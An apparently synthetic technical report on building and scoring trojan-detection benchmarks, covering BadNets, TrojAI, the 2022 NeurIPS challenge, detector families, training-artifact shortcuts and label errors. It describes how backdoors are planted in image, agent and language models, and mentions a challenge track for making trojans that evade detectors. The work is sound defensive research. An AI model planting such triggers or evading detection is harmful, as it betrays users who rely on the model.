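# Designing and judging trojan detection benchmarks: shortcuts, data splits and scores

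## What a trojan detection benchmark measures

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that stays dormant until a particular trigger, such as a patch of pixels, a word or a phrase, appears in the input. A trojan detection benchmark is a collection of neural networks, some with a planted trojan and some without, together with a procedure for scoring detectors. A detector is a program that takes a model and returns a score or a probability that the model is trojaned. A model counts as clean if the benchmark's makers planted nothing in it.

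### A stop sign with a yellow square

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built what has become the standard example in *BadNets*. They started with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images of US signs. Acting as the attacker, they copied training images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each stop sign, changed its label to "speed limit" and trained the network on both the altered copies and the originals. They did not change the architecture.

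The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honestly trained network, a gap unlikely to raise suspicion. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

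That 90.3% is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan produces its intended output. It does not measure how well any detector works.

Ordinary testing misses this kind of sabotage. Gu and colleagues assume that a user hires an outside trainer or downloads a finished model, measures its accuracy on their own images, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. None of those images has a yellow square on it, so the trojaned network passes. An attacker will choose a trigger that is rare in normal operation, because users would otherwise notice the failures, but it need not be exotic. *TrojAI*, the programme page of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing and treats anyone with a certain military patch as a civilian.

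### What the buyer can inspect

Most trojan detection benchmarks assume a buyer who has the finished model and perhaps a few clean example inputs, but not the training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, that this assumption is realistic because organisations get their models from vendors, from open repositories, or by adapting somebody else's pre-trained network.

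This rules out some defences. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) distinguish three levels of detection in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. Dataset-level detection looks for poisoned examples in the training data, which this buyer does not have. Input-level detection checks whether a particular input would set off a trojan, so it can only help once a triggered input has arrived. Model-level detection classifies the model itself as trojaned or clean before anyone uses it, and this is the task in the benchmarks described here.

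The assumption also narrows what counts as a hidden trojan. An attacker can build malicious behaviour into a network's architecture, for instance through a custom activation function. Reese and colleagues exclude such attacks because a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published one and ask about any difference. That leaves trojans that exist only in the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

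### Three families of detector

Weight analysis looks only at a model's weights, without running the model on any input, for statistical traces that planting a trojan may leave. In a typical pipeline that Reese and colleagues describe, a program computes summary figures for each layer (minimum, maximum, mean, various norms, the largest singular values of the weight matrix) and passes them to an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, trained on models labelled clean or trojaned.

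The mechanism is fairly clear in one case, where a trigger pushes any image into a single target class. The network's last layer has to respond to a much wider range of features for that class than for the others, so the weights for that class have an unusually large sum. A team at UC San Diego looked for trojans by running an outlier test on these sums.

Weight analysis is fast, but the trace a trojan leaves in the weights tends to be fainter in larger models, because the change can be spread across more weights. One pipeline from the International Computer Science Institute scored 0.99 on models that detect malicious PDF files and 0.75 on object-detection models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two sets of models differ in many ways besides size, so the comparison only suggests that size explains the gap.

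Trigger inversion goes backwards from the model's outputs to an input pattern that would activate a trojan. The best-known version is from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. Take one label, say "speed limit", and suppose that it is an attacker's target. How small a patch would turn every other sign into that label? The program constructs altered images

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where x is the original image, the mask m picks out the pixels to replace and Δ holds their new colours. It then searches for the smallest mask that makes the network output the target label. After doing this for every label, it compares the sizes. In a clean network each label needs a fairly large patch. In the yellow-square network a small one should be enough for "speed limit", and that outlier raises the alarm.

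Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially once the models got larger. It also gives the buyer a candidate trigger to inspect, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. Inversion is slow, though. In TrojAI's first object-detection round, in 2022, detectors had ten minutes per model, and existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours on average. A team led from Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by narrowing the search early.

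Inversion has two further weaknesses. The search can find a patch that fools a clean network, since honestly trained models have weak spots too. It also has to assume something about the trigger. The basic form of Neural Cleanse looks for a small trigger that sends every input to one label. Xu and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for an "all-to-all" trojan, such as one that turns every digit i into i + 1. TrojAI also used triggers that tint the whole picture like a photo filter, which leave no compact patch to find.

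The remaining family consists of classifiers that learn from collections of labelled models. In MNTD, a method by Xu and colleagues, the defender trains many small "shadow" models for the same task as the suspect model. Some are clean, and others are poisoned with triggers drawn at random from a broad range. The defender runs ten query inputs through each shadow model and trains a classifier to tell from the outputs which models are trojaned, while adjusting the queries to make the outputs as informative as possible. The defender then runs the same ten queries through the suspect model, without needing to see its weights. MNTD reached an average score of 97% across image, speech, text and tabular tasks, using clean data amounting to 2% of the trojaned models' training data.

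These families overlap. Weight analysis usually ends in a classifier trained on labelled models, and so do some inversion systems. TopoTrigger, which the research institute SRI developed for TrojAI, feeds the shape and colour of the triggers it recovers into a neural network trained on labelled examples. This matters for benchmarks because a program trained on labelled models learns whatever separates the labels, whether or not it has anything to do with trojans.

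### From trained models to a score

To build a benchmark, its makers train hundreds or thousands of networks, plant trojans in about half of them, and check that the models do their normal task well and that the trojans work. They label each network as trojaned or clean, then split the collection into sets. TrojAI used three sets. Teams developed their detectors on a public training set with labels. The other two were a secret test set and a secret holdout set, which was used to check whether teams had fitted their detectors too closely to the test set.

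Next, the detectors run. In TrojAI, the teams submitted their programs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the tests. Under the rules in NIST's *Submission* guide, the detector gets one model at a time on a machine without a network connection and outputs the probability that the model is trojaned. If it runs out of time, the testers enter 0.5. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST didn't send the test models to the teams because people could then have studied them by hand, and the aim was an automatic tool.

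The last step is scoring, and five models are enough to show the main quantities. Suppose a detector returns these scores:

| Model | Truth | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | trojaned | 0.9 |
| B | clean | 0.7 |
| C | trojaned | 0.6 |
| D | clean | 0.3 |
| E | clean | 0.1 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The two trojaned and three clean models here form six such pairs. Model A scores higher than all three clean models, while C scores higher than D and E but lower than B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

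A buyer, though, needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags A, B and C. It catches both trojans but also flags one of the three clean models, a false-positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but the detector then misses the trojan in C.

The base rate is the share of trojaned models in the population the buyer is scanning. In the table it is two in five. If the buyer instead scanned 1,000 downloaded models, one of them trojaned, the same detector at the 0.5 threshold would flag about 333 clean models along with the trojaned one. The detector's AUROC would still be 0.83, because AUROC is computed from pairs of one trojaned and one clean model and does not depend on how common each kind is.

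The table does not include attack success rate (ASR). If the trojan in C worked on only 60 of every 100 triggered images, its ASR would be 60%, and the makers would have to decide before running any detector whether C still belongs in the trojaned column.

### TrojAI and the 2022 challenge

TrojAI is by far the larger of the two main programmes. IARPA announced it in February 2019, and work began in 2020. An extension in 2022 added more kinds of AI and a second goal, removing trojans as well as finding them. Four contractors (ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International) led the teams that built detectors, and outsiders could also submit to the public leaderboard. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds between June 2020 and December 2024, not counting an initial "round0". Two of the 27 were about removal.

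According to Reese and colleagues, the testers generated 19,264 models for these rounds, roughly half of them trojaned. Adding up their dataset list by field gives this picture:

| Field | Datasets | Models | Example of a planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | A coloured polygon on a traffic sign changes its class |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | A patch on one zebra makes the model overlook that zebra |
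| Text tasks such as sentiment and question answering | 6 | 6,882 | A word or short phrase changes the output |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | An agent in a grid world heads for lava it should avoid |
| Malware and other cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | A watermark in a program file leads to a wrong label |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | After a trigger phrase, a correct answer drifts into an advertisement |

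The smallest of these models have a few layers and the largest have 9 billion parameters. The datasets exclude another 28,235 models that missed the accuracy requirements or were surplus.

The testers also cut the number of labelled training models, to push teams towards detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples. The first image round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models and 100 test models. The sentiment round of April 2021 had 48 training models and 480 test models, and a language-model round in April 2024 had 12 training models and 12 test models. TrojAI's main metric also changed, from cross-entropy, which grades the stated probabilities, to AUROC.

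The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, with a prize pool of $50,000. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 193 teams joined and 70 made submissions. The detection track used 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned. The challenge's *Tracks* page lists 1,000 each for training, validation and test. All were image classifiers, spread evenly over four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The trojans used either a small patch or a pattern blended over the whole image, and the organisers designed both types to be hard to detect. Unlike TrojAI, the challenge gave participants the test networks, and they could submit predictions for these only five times.

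In other tracks, participants had to identify a trojan's target label, reconstruct the location and shape of the trigger, or build trojans that evade detection. In a final round, teams ran their detectors on 1,000 new networks that the organisers had trojaned with one of the best evasion methods. In the detection track, the winning teams ranked the networks almost perfectly, while MNTD, one of the organisers' baselines, had an AUROC of 63.4%.

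A near-perfect score is evidence of a detector's ability to find trojans only if nothing but the trojan distinguishes trojaned models from clean ones, and the test resembles the situation in which someone will use the detector. The rest of the report explains how these two conditions apply to making a benchmark.

The rules of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge banned "loopholes", such as differences in the Python classes of the saved networks or a counter, stored in some layers, of how many batches of data the network had trained on. A detector that read the counter might separate clean networks from trojaned ones perfectly without using any evidence of a trojan. A feature of this kind, which predicts the label inside the benchmark but has no connection with the trojan, is a shortcut. The same rules allowed any feature derived from the trained parameters. But those parameters also depend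 on the starting point, length and settings of training, so if the makers trained their clean and trojaned networks differently, the weights themselves can contain a shortcut that the rules allow detectors to use.

As for the second condition, a buyer may face an attack that no benchmark includes, and presumably far fewer than half of the networks a buyer might check contain trojans. The type of network can also be unfamiliar. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that works on images often fails on language. Mazeika and colleagues note that most winning entries in 2022 used different methods for different datasets and architectures. Those teams knew in advance which kinds of network they would see and had labelled examples of each.

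## Training clean and trojaned models so that only the trojan differs

A network's final weights are its starting weights plus every change that training made to them. For the plainest training method, stochastic gradient descent, this is a sum:

θ_T = θ_0 − η_1·g_1 − η_2·g_2 − … − η_T·g_T

Here θ_0 stands for the starting weights, g_t for the gradient from the batch of examples at step t, η_t for the learning rate, and T for the number of steps. A trojan enters the sum through the gradients, because some batches contain poisoned examples. But the final weights also depend on the starting weights, the learning rate, the number of steps and, in practice, the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Each of these can leave a training artifact, a trace in the weights of how the network was trained. The artifact becomes a shortcut if it correlates with the labels.

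Benchmark makers can accidentally train trojaned networks for more steps than clean ones. If they add poisoned copies that enlarge the training set by 10%, as Gu and colleagues did with their stop signs, and keep the number of passes through the data the same, every trojaned network gets 10% more steps. Stopping when accuracy levels off doesn't necessarily help, since a network may need longer to learn both its task and the trojan.

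### Reading training settings off the weights

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) measured how much of a network's training history can be recovered from its weights. They trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly drawn settings, including the image dataset (five options), optimizer (three), starting-weight method (four), batch size (32 to 256) and learning rate (0.0002 to 0.005). They saved each network at 20 points during training, which gave 320,000 snapshots, and then trained other classifiers to predict the settings from the weights alone.

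On networks that shared one architecture, their best classifier predicted five of six settings fairly accurately. The exception was batch size. A linear classifier was nearly as accurate for the dataset, optimizer and activation function, using only 480 summary statistics, such as the mean, variance and percentiles of each type of weight in each layer. Most of the information about the optimizer was in the bias weights of the convolutional layers. In another experiment, the researchers could identify how the starting weights had been chosen from just 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, even after training had finished.

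*MLDS* (Clemens, 2021) reports accuracies for a related task, identifying the source of a network's training data. With five possible sources and 1,000 example networks for each, a small neural network picked the right source 99 to 100% of the time. With 100 sources it was right 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. A random forest was right only 5% of the time on the same 100 sources, so a weak classifier's failure is poor evidence that the training data left no trace in the network.

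Eilertsen and colleagues varied their settings far more than a careful benchmark maker would. One of their options sets every starting weight to 0.1. But a shortcut doesn't need a large difference. Suppose that some statistic of the weights follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that the average for trojaned networks is d standard deviations higher. A detector that reads only this statistic has

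AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and a gap of three gives 0.98.

Small gaps in many statistics can also combine into a large one. If k statistics are independent and each has a gap of d, their best weighted sum has a gap of d·√k. With 480 statistics, a gap of 0.14 in each gives a combined gap of about three. Real statistics are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, and a detector needs enough labelled models to learn the direction of each gap. Still, a classifier can in principle rank the networks almost perfectly using differences too small to notice in a histogram.

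### The near-perfect scores of 2022

Mazeika and colleagues, who organised the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, gave their trojaned networks a different training history from the clean ones to make detection harder. They started each trojaned network from the parameters of a clean one and fine-tuned it with similarity losses, extra penalty terms that keep a network close to the distribution of clean networks. They also trained for specificity, meaning that a network should react to its own trigger and behave normally on a different one.

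This worked fairly well against existing detectors. Neural Cleanse, the strongest baseline, had an AUROC of 73.7%, and ABS, which looks for neurons that respond abnormally to artificial stimulation, had 62.9%. The participants did far better. A team from Exness won the detection track with 99.98%, followed by QCRI with 99.96% and HRI with 99.5%.

The Exness team computed simple summary statistics of each layer's parameters, concatenated them and trained simple regression models on them. This worked well on three of the four image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The entry probably used other methods too. Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022) describes three successive approaches, each devised as rivals caught up, and Mazeika and colleagues list the team among those that also used trigger inversion.

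These features closely resemble the 480 statistics from which Eilertsen and colleagues had predicted optimizers and datasets two years earlier. The winning scores show that the two groups of networks differed, and differed a lot. They don't show why. Mazeika and colleagues take the result to suggest that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, which they call good news for defenders. That may be right. But their paper mentions no second phase of training for the clean networks, so the layer statistics could have picked up any of the following:

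- the trojan itself
- the additional training steps
- the similarity losses, which might, for example, leave a network unusually close to the average clean one
- the specificity training, in which networks presumably saw many patches that were not their trigger and learned to ignore them

The items after the first are conjectures based on how the organisers made the networks. The paper reports no experiment that would tell the four apart.

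The target-label track, in which every network contained a trojan, offers some evidence for the organisers' reading. The best team named the right label for 98.6% of the networks. An artifact that all trojaned networks share can't reveal which label a particular attacker picked, so these networks did contain recoverable information about the trojans. However, the top teams in that track used trigger inversion, so their success shows that a detector could have found the trojans, but not that the layer statistics detected them.

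The organisers could have tested whether extra training explained the separation by using matched clean models, which go through the same training steps as the trojaned ones but with harmless data in place of the trojan data. They would have fine-tuned clean networks from other clean networks, with the same losses and number of steps, on patched images with correct labels. If the layer statistics still separated the groups at 99.98%, extra training could not be the explanation.

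### Linear weight classification

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) test whether a flat boundary can separate clean from trojaned models when each weight is treated as one coordinate. Their method doesn't rely on any theory of what a trojan looks like. It needs a separate classifier for each architecture, trained on labelled models of that architecture.

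1. **Subtract a reference.** If all the models started from one published pre-trained model, subtract its weights. What remains is the change that fine-tuning made.
2. **Standardise.** Divide each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's weight matrix) by its standard deviation. After a subtraction this removes the overall size of the change and keeps its pattern, so a network that moved twice as far in the same direction looks the same as before.
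3. **Sort, if the models lack a common starting point.** Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their connections, changes the order of the weights and leaves the network's behaviour untouched. The 17th weight of one network therefore has no counterpart in another. Listing each tensor's values from smallest to largest solves this, since the 17th smallest value is comparable across networks. The cost is that all information about position disappears.
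4. **Select.** Keep the 25 tensors that best separate held-out models, and within them the 1,000 entries whose individual AUROC is furthest from 0.5.
5. **Fit.** Train a logistic regression, which gives each entry x_i a coefficient w_i and outputs the probability 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

The method did very well on most datasets, as these AUROC figures show:

| Dataset | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
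|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI object detection, August 2022 | shared pre-trained model | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| TrojAI image classification, September 2022 | shared pre-trained model | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TrojAI object detection, February 2023 | shared pre-trained model | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| TrojAI question answering (the later dataset) | shared pre-trained model | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TrojAI reinforcement learning, first dataset tested | random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
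| TrojAI reinforcement learning, second dataset tested | random weights | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge, MNIST | no shared model | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge, CIFAR-10 | no shared model | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, CIFAR-100 | no shared model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, GTSRB | no shared model | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The TrojAI figures come from NIST's secret test sets. The test labels for the 2022 challenge were still secret, so Huster and colleagues repeatedly held out a tenth of the 250 labelled networks for each task.

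The classifier's only clear failure was on the object-detection dataset of February 2023, whose test models had different triggers and a different distribution from the training models. A form of trigger inversion reached 0.93 on the same dataset. The classifier may have failed because it had learned an artifact of the training collection or because it had learned a real trace of the particular trojans in that collection, and the result doesn't show which.

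Huster and colleagues state that all the 2022 challenge networks started from random weights, while the organisers say they fine-tuned the trojaned networks from clean ones. These accounts can both be true if the clean networks started from different random weights, which would also explain why sorting helps so much on this dataset. But Huster and colleagues don't mention the fine-tuning, and it matters for interpreting the scores of 0.87 to 1.00. Those scores have the same ambiguity as the winning entries' scores because they come from the same networks.

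Their other experiment is more informative on this point. They trained 400 networks from scratch, with no separate fine-tuning phase, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Some networks were clean, and others had a trojan triggered by either a checkerboard or a faint watermark. The trojans worked on every triggered image, and clean and trojaned networks were equally accurate on ordinary images (90% for one architecture, 93% for the other). With sorting, 20 labelled networks were enough to get an AUROC above 0.95 on both architectures.

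The researchers then trained the classifier on one trigger and tested it on the other. They divided the clean networks between the two sides, so that no network appeared in both:

| Architecture | Trained on | Tested on | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | watermark | checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | watermark | checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | checkerboard | watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
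| Convolutional | checkerboard | watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

This is the best evidence here that a trojan leaves a general mark in the weights, because neither fine-tuning nor the appearance of one particular trigger can explain the result. But the controls are incomplete. Huster and colleagues don't report whether the two groups trained for the same number of steps, and they didn't train clean networks on images that carried the checkerboard or watermark with the correct label. The classifier might therefore be responding to a longer training run, or to altered images in the training data, whatever their labels. The networks were also very small by current standards.

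### One source model or many random starts

TrojAI's testers concluded that fine-tuning many models from a single source makes trojan detection significantly easier, because a detector can subtract the source model and search the difference for odd behaviour. Models that start from different random weights end up with very different final weights, which hampers weight analysis. The testers therefore trained from scratch whenever they could, but they had to fine-tune for the object-detection and large-language-model rounds.

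When every model in a collection, clean or trojaned, starts from the same source, the models vary less and a faint trace of the trojan stands out. This can make the benchmark easier than the buyer's situation, but the benchmark can still be fair, because the source doesn't predict the label. Subtracting the source is a good technique if the buyer knows which published model the vendor started from. A benchmark has a shortcut when the starting point depends on the label, as in 2022, when trojaned networks started from finished clean networks.

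The results of Huster and colleagues mostly fit the testers' view. Unsorted weights gave 0.96 or more in three out of four cases on collections with a shared source, but were near chance on the 2022 networks for MNIST and GTSRB. However, they also gave 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and on a reinforcement-learning dataset whose models started from random weights, and neither result follows from the argument about swapped neurons.

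TrojAI's testers found that trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch than on fine-tuned ones, so training from scratch does not make a benchmark harder for every detector. The starting point therefore changes how families of detectors rank against each other, and a benchmark that uses only one starting point will favour one family.

### Narrow fine-tuning in language models

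Most benchmark makers can't train hundreds of language models from scratch, so they fine-tune an existing one, often on a small dataset devoted to a single behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned to treat a false fact as true, give bad advice, express a love of cats or conceal a secret word in a guessing game. These behaviours are not trojans, since they need no trigger, but people build trojaned language models in much the same way.

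The team fed 10,000 random pieces of web text to each fine-tuned model and to the original it came from. At each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words) they recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes internally, in a middle layer. Then they averaged the difference over all the texts:

δ_j = average of (h_fine-tuned,j − h_original,j)

where h_j is the activation at token position j. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, yet the average difference pointed straight to its subject. When the team translated δ into words, a model trained on false facts about baking gave "culinary", and one trained on risky financial advice gave "stocks" and "investments". Adding δ to the activations while a model was writing made it produce text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

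To measure how much this reveals, they gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five test prompts per model, the agent identified at least the broad idea for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent identified specific details for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%.

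Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. If a benchmark compares narrowly fine-tuned trojaned models with the original chat model, or with broadly trained versions of it, a detector could therefore score well by recognising narrow training rather than the trojan. The trace of narrow training was still readable when measured against the raw pre-trained model instead of the chat model. In ten such comparisons (five false facts in two models), the agent did about as well as before.

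Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its error by favoring baking in all its predictions. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested, and predictions on unrelated text better in two. The result on unrelated text is unclear for the third, a small Gemma model, because almost any replacement of this kind did it some damage.

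If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning examples and mixed in ordinary web text. One web text for every ten examples already weakened the trace considerably. At one for one, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Mixing in unrelated text may therefore weaken the trojan as well as the trace, so a benchmark maker has to check both. The researchers also warn that other artifacts may remain once this one is gone.

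### A procedure for matching the two groups

Benchmark makers can fix this by deciding everything else about a model before they decide whether it will be clean or trojaned, and by letting that label change only the trojan data. This method has four parts, each with a drawback.

1. **Draw the settings from shared ranges.** Choose the architecture, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of steps at random before deciding whether the model will be trojaned. Fix the number of steps and not the number of passes, since poisoning may enlarge the dataset. The cost is that some settings will produce inaccurate models or trojans that don't work, and throwing these away can skew the ranges again. Eilertsen and colleagues ran into this problem. After they discarded failed training runs, some ways of choosing the starting weights were underrepresented, and they had to even out the numbers. In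 a benchmark, the safe rule is to discard a failed model's partner too, which wastes good models.

2. **Give each trojaned model a matched clean one.** Every phase and every extra loss that the trojaned model gets, the clean one gets too. Where the trojaned model sees a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit", the clean one might see the same picture labelled "stop". Clean models are then no longer cheap. In a benchmark the size of the 2022 detection track, 1,500 clean networks would each need a second training phase. For language models, the clean partner's data should also be as narrow as the trojaned model's, with the same share of unrelated text.

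3. **Use the same random seed within each pair.** The two models then start from identical weights and see their batches in the same order, so any difference between them comes from the substituted examples. But the pairing is itself information. Anyone who holds both models can find out that they are twins, and knows that exactly one is trojaned. Both twins therefore belong in the same set, and detectors should see one model at a time, as in TrojAI. In the 2022 challenge, where participants had all the test networks on their own machines, paired seeds would have opened a new loophole. Pairing also means that 1,000 models contain only 500 independent starting points.

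4. **Use many starting points, each for both labels.** When training from scratch, this means a new seed for each pair. When fine-tuning, it means several source models, each with equal numbers of clean and trojaned descendants. Otherwise a detector may learn what a trojan looks like relative to one particular source. Besides the computing time, this spreads the labelled models thinly.

The last step can leave very few models in each group. Linear weight classification generally needs about 50 labelled models per architecture. TrojAI's language collection of January 2022 had about 23 training models for each of nine combinations of task and architecture, and many of the nine classifiers did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the much larger test set to the training data, all nine scored at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. Benchmark makers who spread a small collection over many sources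 should expect lower scores for this reason alone.

### When a trace counts as evidence

One can object that this matching removes a clue that real attackers leave behind. TrojAI's testers had in mind an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads the result under a similar name. That fine-tuning also leaves traces, and a detector should arguably be allowed to use them.

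It should, if honest models lack them. The value of a trace depends on how much more common it is among the trojaned models a buyer might meet than among the clean ones:

P(trace | trojaned) / P(trace | clean)

In a benchmark that fine-tunes only its trojaned models, signs of fine-tuning identify those models perfectly. Outside the benchmark, many clean models are fine-tuned too. If, for example, all trojaned models and 80% of clean ones were fine-tuned, learning that a model was fine-tuned would multiply the odds of a trojan by only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. A buyer's estimate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.25 in 1,000. Fine-tuning is more suspicious when a seller presents a model as an unmodified copy of a published one, but then the buyer only needs to compare the two files.

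It also matters whether an attacker could avoid leaving the trace without weakening the trojan. An attacker who plants a trojan by poisoning the data of an ordinary training run leaves no sign of a second training phase. If the trojan works just as well that way, a detector that relies on signs of a second phase will miss it. A trace that the trojan needs to work is much harder to remove.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, by Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) at UC San Diego, compares the classes within one network and looks for one whose last-layer weights have an unusually large sum. The trojan's target class stands out in this way because of how the trojan works. A longer training run or a different optimizer would presumably affect all classes in a broadly similar way, so it shouldn't make just one of them stand out. The test also identifies the suspected target class, which the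 buyer can then investigate. The paper evaluates the test on more than 700 models, with five datasets and six types of trigger, and reports 100% detection on datasets commonly used in trojan research.

Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights in the image classifiers of September 2022 distinguishes trojaned from clean models no better than chance, although trojaned networks might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. Yet a random forest given the size of each tensor separately classifies 64% of held-out models correctly. The researchers say they have no strong justification for why these sizes should be informative. The signal could be a real trace of the trojans or a leftover from training, and a benchmark's users can judge which is more likely only if they know how the clean models were made.

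Even the outlier test, which is designed for trojans that send every triggered input to one class, can have this problem. The natural spread of the sums varies between architectures and datasets, so a user with many labelled models would want to use them to set the alarm threshold. If the clean models in that collection had a different training history from the trojaned ones, the threshold could be wrong for the models a buyer receives.

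## Deciding which models count as trojaned and which as clean

A label in a trojan detection benchmark records what the makers did to a model, which may not match how the model behaves. In TrojAI, every model comes with a file containing a single integer that indicates whether the makers embedded a trigger. But an attempt to plant a trojan can fail and leave a network that ignores its trigger, and a network that nobody tampered with can have a weakness that works much like a trojan. Sometimes the label is also an incorrect record of what the makers did.

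### Wrong labels

In TrojAI's sentiment round of March 2021, models classified film and product reviews as positive or negative. According to a correction on the dataset's page, NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*, some models labeled clean contain a trigger because of a packaging error. The correction lists 158 of the 1,656 training models, 47 of the 504 test models and 38 of the 504 holdout models. It doesn't explain the error, but packaging normally just copies finished files, so some trojaned networks may have ended up in folders meant for clean ones. NIST suggests that researchers ignore this dataset and use the similar one from April 2021.

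According to the official record, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2021), half of the test models had a trojan by design. The other 252 were labeled clean, but 47 of those labels (18.7%) were wrong.

To see what this does to a score, suppose that a share e of the clean labels are wrong and that a detector recognises every trojan without error. AUROC compares a random model labelled trojaned with a random one labelled clean. With probability 1 − e, the one labelled clean really is clean, and the detector ranks the pair correctly. With probability e, both contain a trojan. The detector has no reason to put either first, so it agrees with the labels half the time:

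AUROC = (1 − e) · 1 + e · ½ = 1 − e/2

If 10% of the clean labels are wrong, a flawless detector scores 0.95. On the March 2021 test set it would score about 0.91.

TrojAI has also had the opposite error. NIST told participants that a software bug in the first image round, in June 2020, had left four models labelled "poisoned" but without a trigger, two in the training set and two in the test set. Since the test set had 50 models labelled trojaned, a flawless detector could still score 0.98 rather than 1.

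Both errors fit in one formula. Let f be the share of wrong labels among the models labelled trojaned, and A the AUROC that a detector would have against the correct labels. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) · (1 − e − f)

Label errors move every score towards chance, and they lower the scores of good detectors the most. Two detectors with true scores of 0.95 and 0.80 would have scored 0.87 and 0.74 on the March 2021 test set. This assumes that detectors score mislabelled models the same way as correctly labelled models of the same true kind.

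The damage is worse under cross-entropy, TrojAI's original main metric, because it penalizes confident errors. A detector that assigned a 99% probability of being trojaned to every model with a trigger and 1% to every other model would have scored about 0.44 on that test set, compared with 0.69 for answering 50% every time.

Reese and colleagues left this round out of their study of which model settings affect detectors because, they say, some clean models were poisoned and the teams solved the round immediately. These reasons seem to conflict, because a detector that responded only to the presence of a trigger could not score above 0.91. If a team scored well above that, its detector was using some other feature to separate the deliberately trojaned models from the accidental ones. This is possible because the training labels contained the same error, so a detector trained on them could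 have learned to call the accidental ones clean.

Benchmark makers can catch most such mistakes by testing every model on every trigger in the collection, using the packaged files that detectors will receive. A trojaned model should react to its own trigger, and a clean model should not react to any. NIST ran a similar check earlier in the process. It inserted each candidate trigger, such as the word "cromulent" or the phrase "I watched an 8D movie.", into film reviews and checked on 100 clean models that the trigger did not shift the sentiment by itself. Repeating that check on the packaged clean models would probably have exposed the contamination.

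### Admission rules

Even when the record is correct, makers don't release every model they train. TrojAI's rules set a minimum for the ordinary task and another for the trojan, as in these three rounds:

| Round | Ordinary task | Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | accuracy of at least 80% | works on at least 95% of triggered texts |
| Question answering, August 2023 | F1 above 0.75 | F1 above 0.75 on triggered questions |
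| Language models, April 2024 | above 0.38 on MMLU | ASR above 95% for every trigger in the model |

F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the expected answer. On triggered questions, the expected answer is the attacker's, so F1 is used instead of ASR. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 0.25.

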